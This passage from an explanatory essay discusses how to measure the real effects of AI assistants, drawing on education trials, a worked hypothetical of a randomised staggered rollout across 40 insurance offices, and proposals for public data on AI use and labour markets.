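2. Classifiers find moments in students' chats when learning might be taking place.
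3. Graders score those moments, for example on whether the student achieved their aim.
4. Other graders follow the same student over time and look for changes in engagement and persistence.
5. Tests from outside OpenAI measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them through ChatGPT before, during and after they have access.

The fifth part provides a real baseline and is the most useful for measuring effects. The graders can score only chats, so they can't score students who don't have the assistant. A student who becomes more persistent in conversations with ChatGPT might have become more persistent without it, or may simply have learned what it responds to.

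OpenAI also intends to use the measurements to improve its models. That is a sensible way to build a better tutor, but it makes the graders less useful as evidence. If a developer adjusts a model until its chats get high scores, the scores may rise without students learning more, and only a separate test can show whether they have.

OpenAI ran a trial that randomly assigned more than 300 college students to revise with one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, or with ordinary websites and no AI. Quizzes before the trial let the researchers adjust for what students already knew. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but scores in neuroscience did not differ clearly.

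OpenAI published both results, to its credit, and partly attributes the weaker one to technical problems that reduced study time. This may well be true, but researchers tend to look harder for faults behind a disappointing result than a welcome one, and a developer has an obvious reason to do so.

Developers have to take part, because only they can randomise features inside their products or identify which version a person used. Outsiders can do most of the other work. In the Sierra Leone trial, an outside company wrote and scored the tests, which removed one large source of bias. But Google staff led the writing of the report, and according to the AEA RCT Registry entry, the data are not available to the public or on request, so nobody else can check the analysis.

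*Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more independent trial, of an AI mathematics tutor. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, commissioned it, so the developer didn't choose its own evaluator. Each school gives the tutor to some year groups, chosen at random, and the others act as controls. This means that no school takes part without getting the tutor, and researchers can compare children of the same age at different schools. The design would suit assistants too.

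### Forty offices, from start to finish

A hypothetical insurance company wants to give its staff a general-purpose assistant. It has 40 offices, each with 50 people who together settle about 8,500 claims in six months. Each claim takes around five hours of work.

The company first publishes a plan. The main outcome it will measure is the hours of work per claim, and the main harm is the share of claims with a serious error, such as a wrong refusal. It will also record complaints and, twice a year, test how well a sample of staff can settle a claim without AI. It commits to halting the launch if the share of claims with serious errors rises by more than half a percentage point.

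For six months, every office works as usual. The company gets data on hours from its existing records and surveys staff anonymously about their use of chatbots. Reviewers check 400 randomly chosen claims from each office, without knowing which office they came from. Six months is too short to reveal seasonal patterns, but that matters little because the waiting offices will go through the same seasons as the others.

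A computer then sorts the offices at random into three groups with similar baseline figures:

| | 20 offices | 12 offices | 8 offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Months 7–12 | Assistant | Waiting | Waiting |
| Months 13–18 | Assistant | Assistant | Holdout group |
| From month 19 | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

Suppose the offices' average hours per claim have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their averages in one half-year correlate at 0.8 with those in the next. The smallest saving the company could reliably detect would be about 0.44 hours per claim without the baseline and about 0.27 hours with it.

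This design does not vary the share of each office's staff who get the assistant. Splitting the first 20 offices into two groups of ten would reveal only very large spillovers.

These are the results after 12 months:

| | First 20 offices, before and after | Waiting offices, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per claim | 5.0, then 4.5 | 5.0, then 4.8 | 0.3 hours saved |
| Claims with a serious error | 2.0%, then 2.9% | 2.0%, then 2.1% | 0.8 points more |
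| Staff who use any chatbot weekly | 35%, then 85% | 35%, then 45% | 40 points more |

The 95% confidence interval for the saving is about 0.1 to 0.5 hours. For the rise in errors, it is about 0.1 to 1.5 points, assuming claims from the same office are similar enough to halve the information in the sample. Both effects are probably real, but neither estimate is precise.

The company can now weigh the time saved against the added errors. On average, the assistant saves 0.3 hours and adds 0.008 serious errors per claim, so it saves 37.5 hours of work for each extra serious error. If such an error costs more than those hours are worth, counting both the correction and the harm to the customer, the launch has made the company worse off.

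Errors have risen by more than the limit in the plan, so the company pauses to add a rule that a second person must check every refusal the assistant helped to write. The first 20 offices adopt the rule, and the 12 offices start with it in month 13. Comparing these offices with the eight holdouts will show whether errors come back down, whether the time saved lasts, and how much the staff's own skills have changed. The estimates will be less precise than before because only eight offices remain for comparison.

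The company also logs every update to the assistant. If errors jump in all 32 offices in the week of an update, but not in the other eight, the update is the most likely cause.

### Who would keep the records

An insurance company can measure its own claims, but it can't tell whether employees who leave find other jobs or whether its rivals lose business. Nobody currently holds all the records needed to answer such questions.

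| Record holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Jobs and pay at most firms, going back years before the launch | Reliable records of who uses AI |
| Developer | Who used which version, when and for what | What happened to its users elsewhere, and anything about non-users |
| Regulator | Reports of faults and accidents | Outcomes from before the launch |

Official figures on the use of AI are still poor. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, shows that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened a survey question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used for any business function. The reported share rose from 10% to 17%. An analyst who missed the new wording would conclude that the use of AI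 had suddenly grown by 70%.

Goldschlag makes 11 proposals, most of which build on records that US agencies already collect. Three would help most with baselines:

- The Census Bureau would add occupations to its quarterly figures on hiring and pay, which cover millions of workers. They would then show which kinds of work were growing or shrinking, without relying on small surveys.
- It would link firms' survey answers about AI to the same records, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, both before and after they started.
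- Developers would share lists of their business customers with the agencies, under strict privacy rules.

Even with these links, researchers would still be comparing firms that chose AI with firms that did not, and Goldschlag accepts that such statistics can't establish causes alone. A developer could solve this by offering free training to a random half of its new business customers and giving the agency the list. The agency could then compare hiring and pay in the two halves for years, without sending anyone a questionnaire or showing the developer any firm's records.

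Under the US government's AI Action Plan, the Department of Labor is to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the launch as pending and proposes that the Hub collect and analyse data often enough for policymakers to respond quickly. The Hub would be a natural place to store baselines, particularly for occupations that AI has hardly reached.

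Legal duties mostly concern what happens after a launch. The EU's AI Act requires post-market monitoring, in which providers of high-risk AI systems collect data on how those systems perform in use. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of medical devices that use AI, but the request created no duties. Performance in use is worth monitoring, but it is closer to accuracy than to outcomes, and the EU's monitoring duty does not require a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A general-purpose assistant falls largely outside both efforts unless somebody adapts it for a high-risk or medical use.

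### Is it worth the cost and the delay?

Collecting the data is usually the smaller part of the work. If each check takes 15 minutes, the insurance company's reviewers would spend 12,000 hours checking claims over 18 months, about 0.2% of the staff's working time. Most of the other figures come from records the company already keeps.

At 0.3 hours per claim, the 20 offices that waited from month 7 to month 12 gave up about 51,000 hours of savings, but they also avoided about 1,360 serious errors. If the company had launched everywhere at once, it would have had both the savings and the errors, and could not have told how much of either came from the assistant.

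Recording a baseline need not delay the launch. Companies often take months to negotiate a contract, check security and train staff, and they can measure outcomes in the meantime. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) reported in March 2025, ten months before students got the app, that Estonia had launched the AI Leap initiative.

Like the Kenyan trial, the Sierra Leone trial tested a model that is already out of date, because a school that reads the results now will use a newer version of Gemini. But the widening gap between strong and weak students may persist with newer versions, since Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and reading ability are among the main barriers for students who start behind. A series of short trials is more useful than one long trial for measuring the effect on test scores, as long as the tests are comparable.

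A small organisation has a better reason not to run its own trial. A firm with six offices could not get a clear answer however carefully it planned, so it should keep its records from before the launch and offer them to a larger study.
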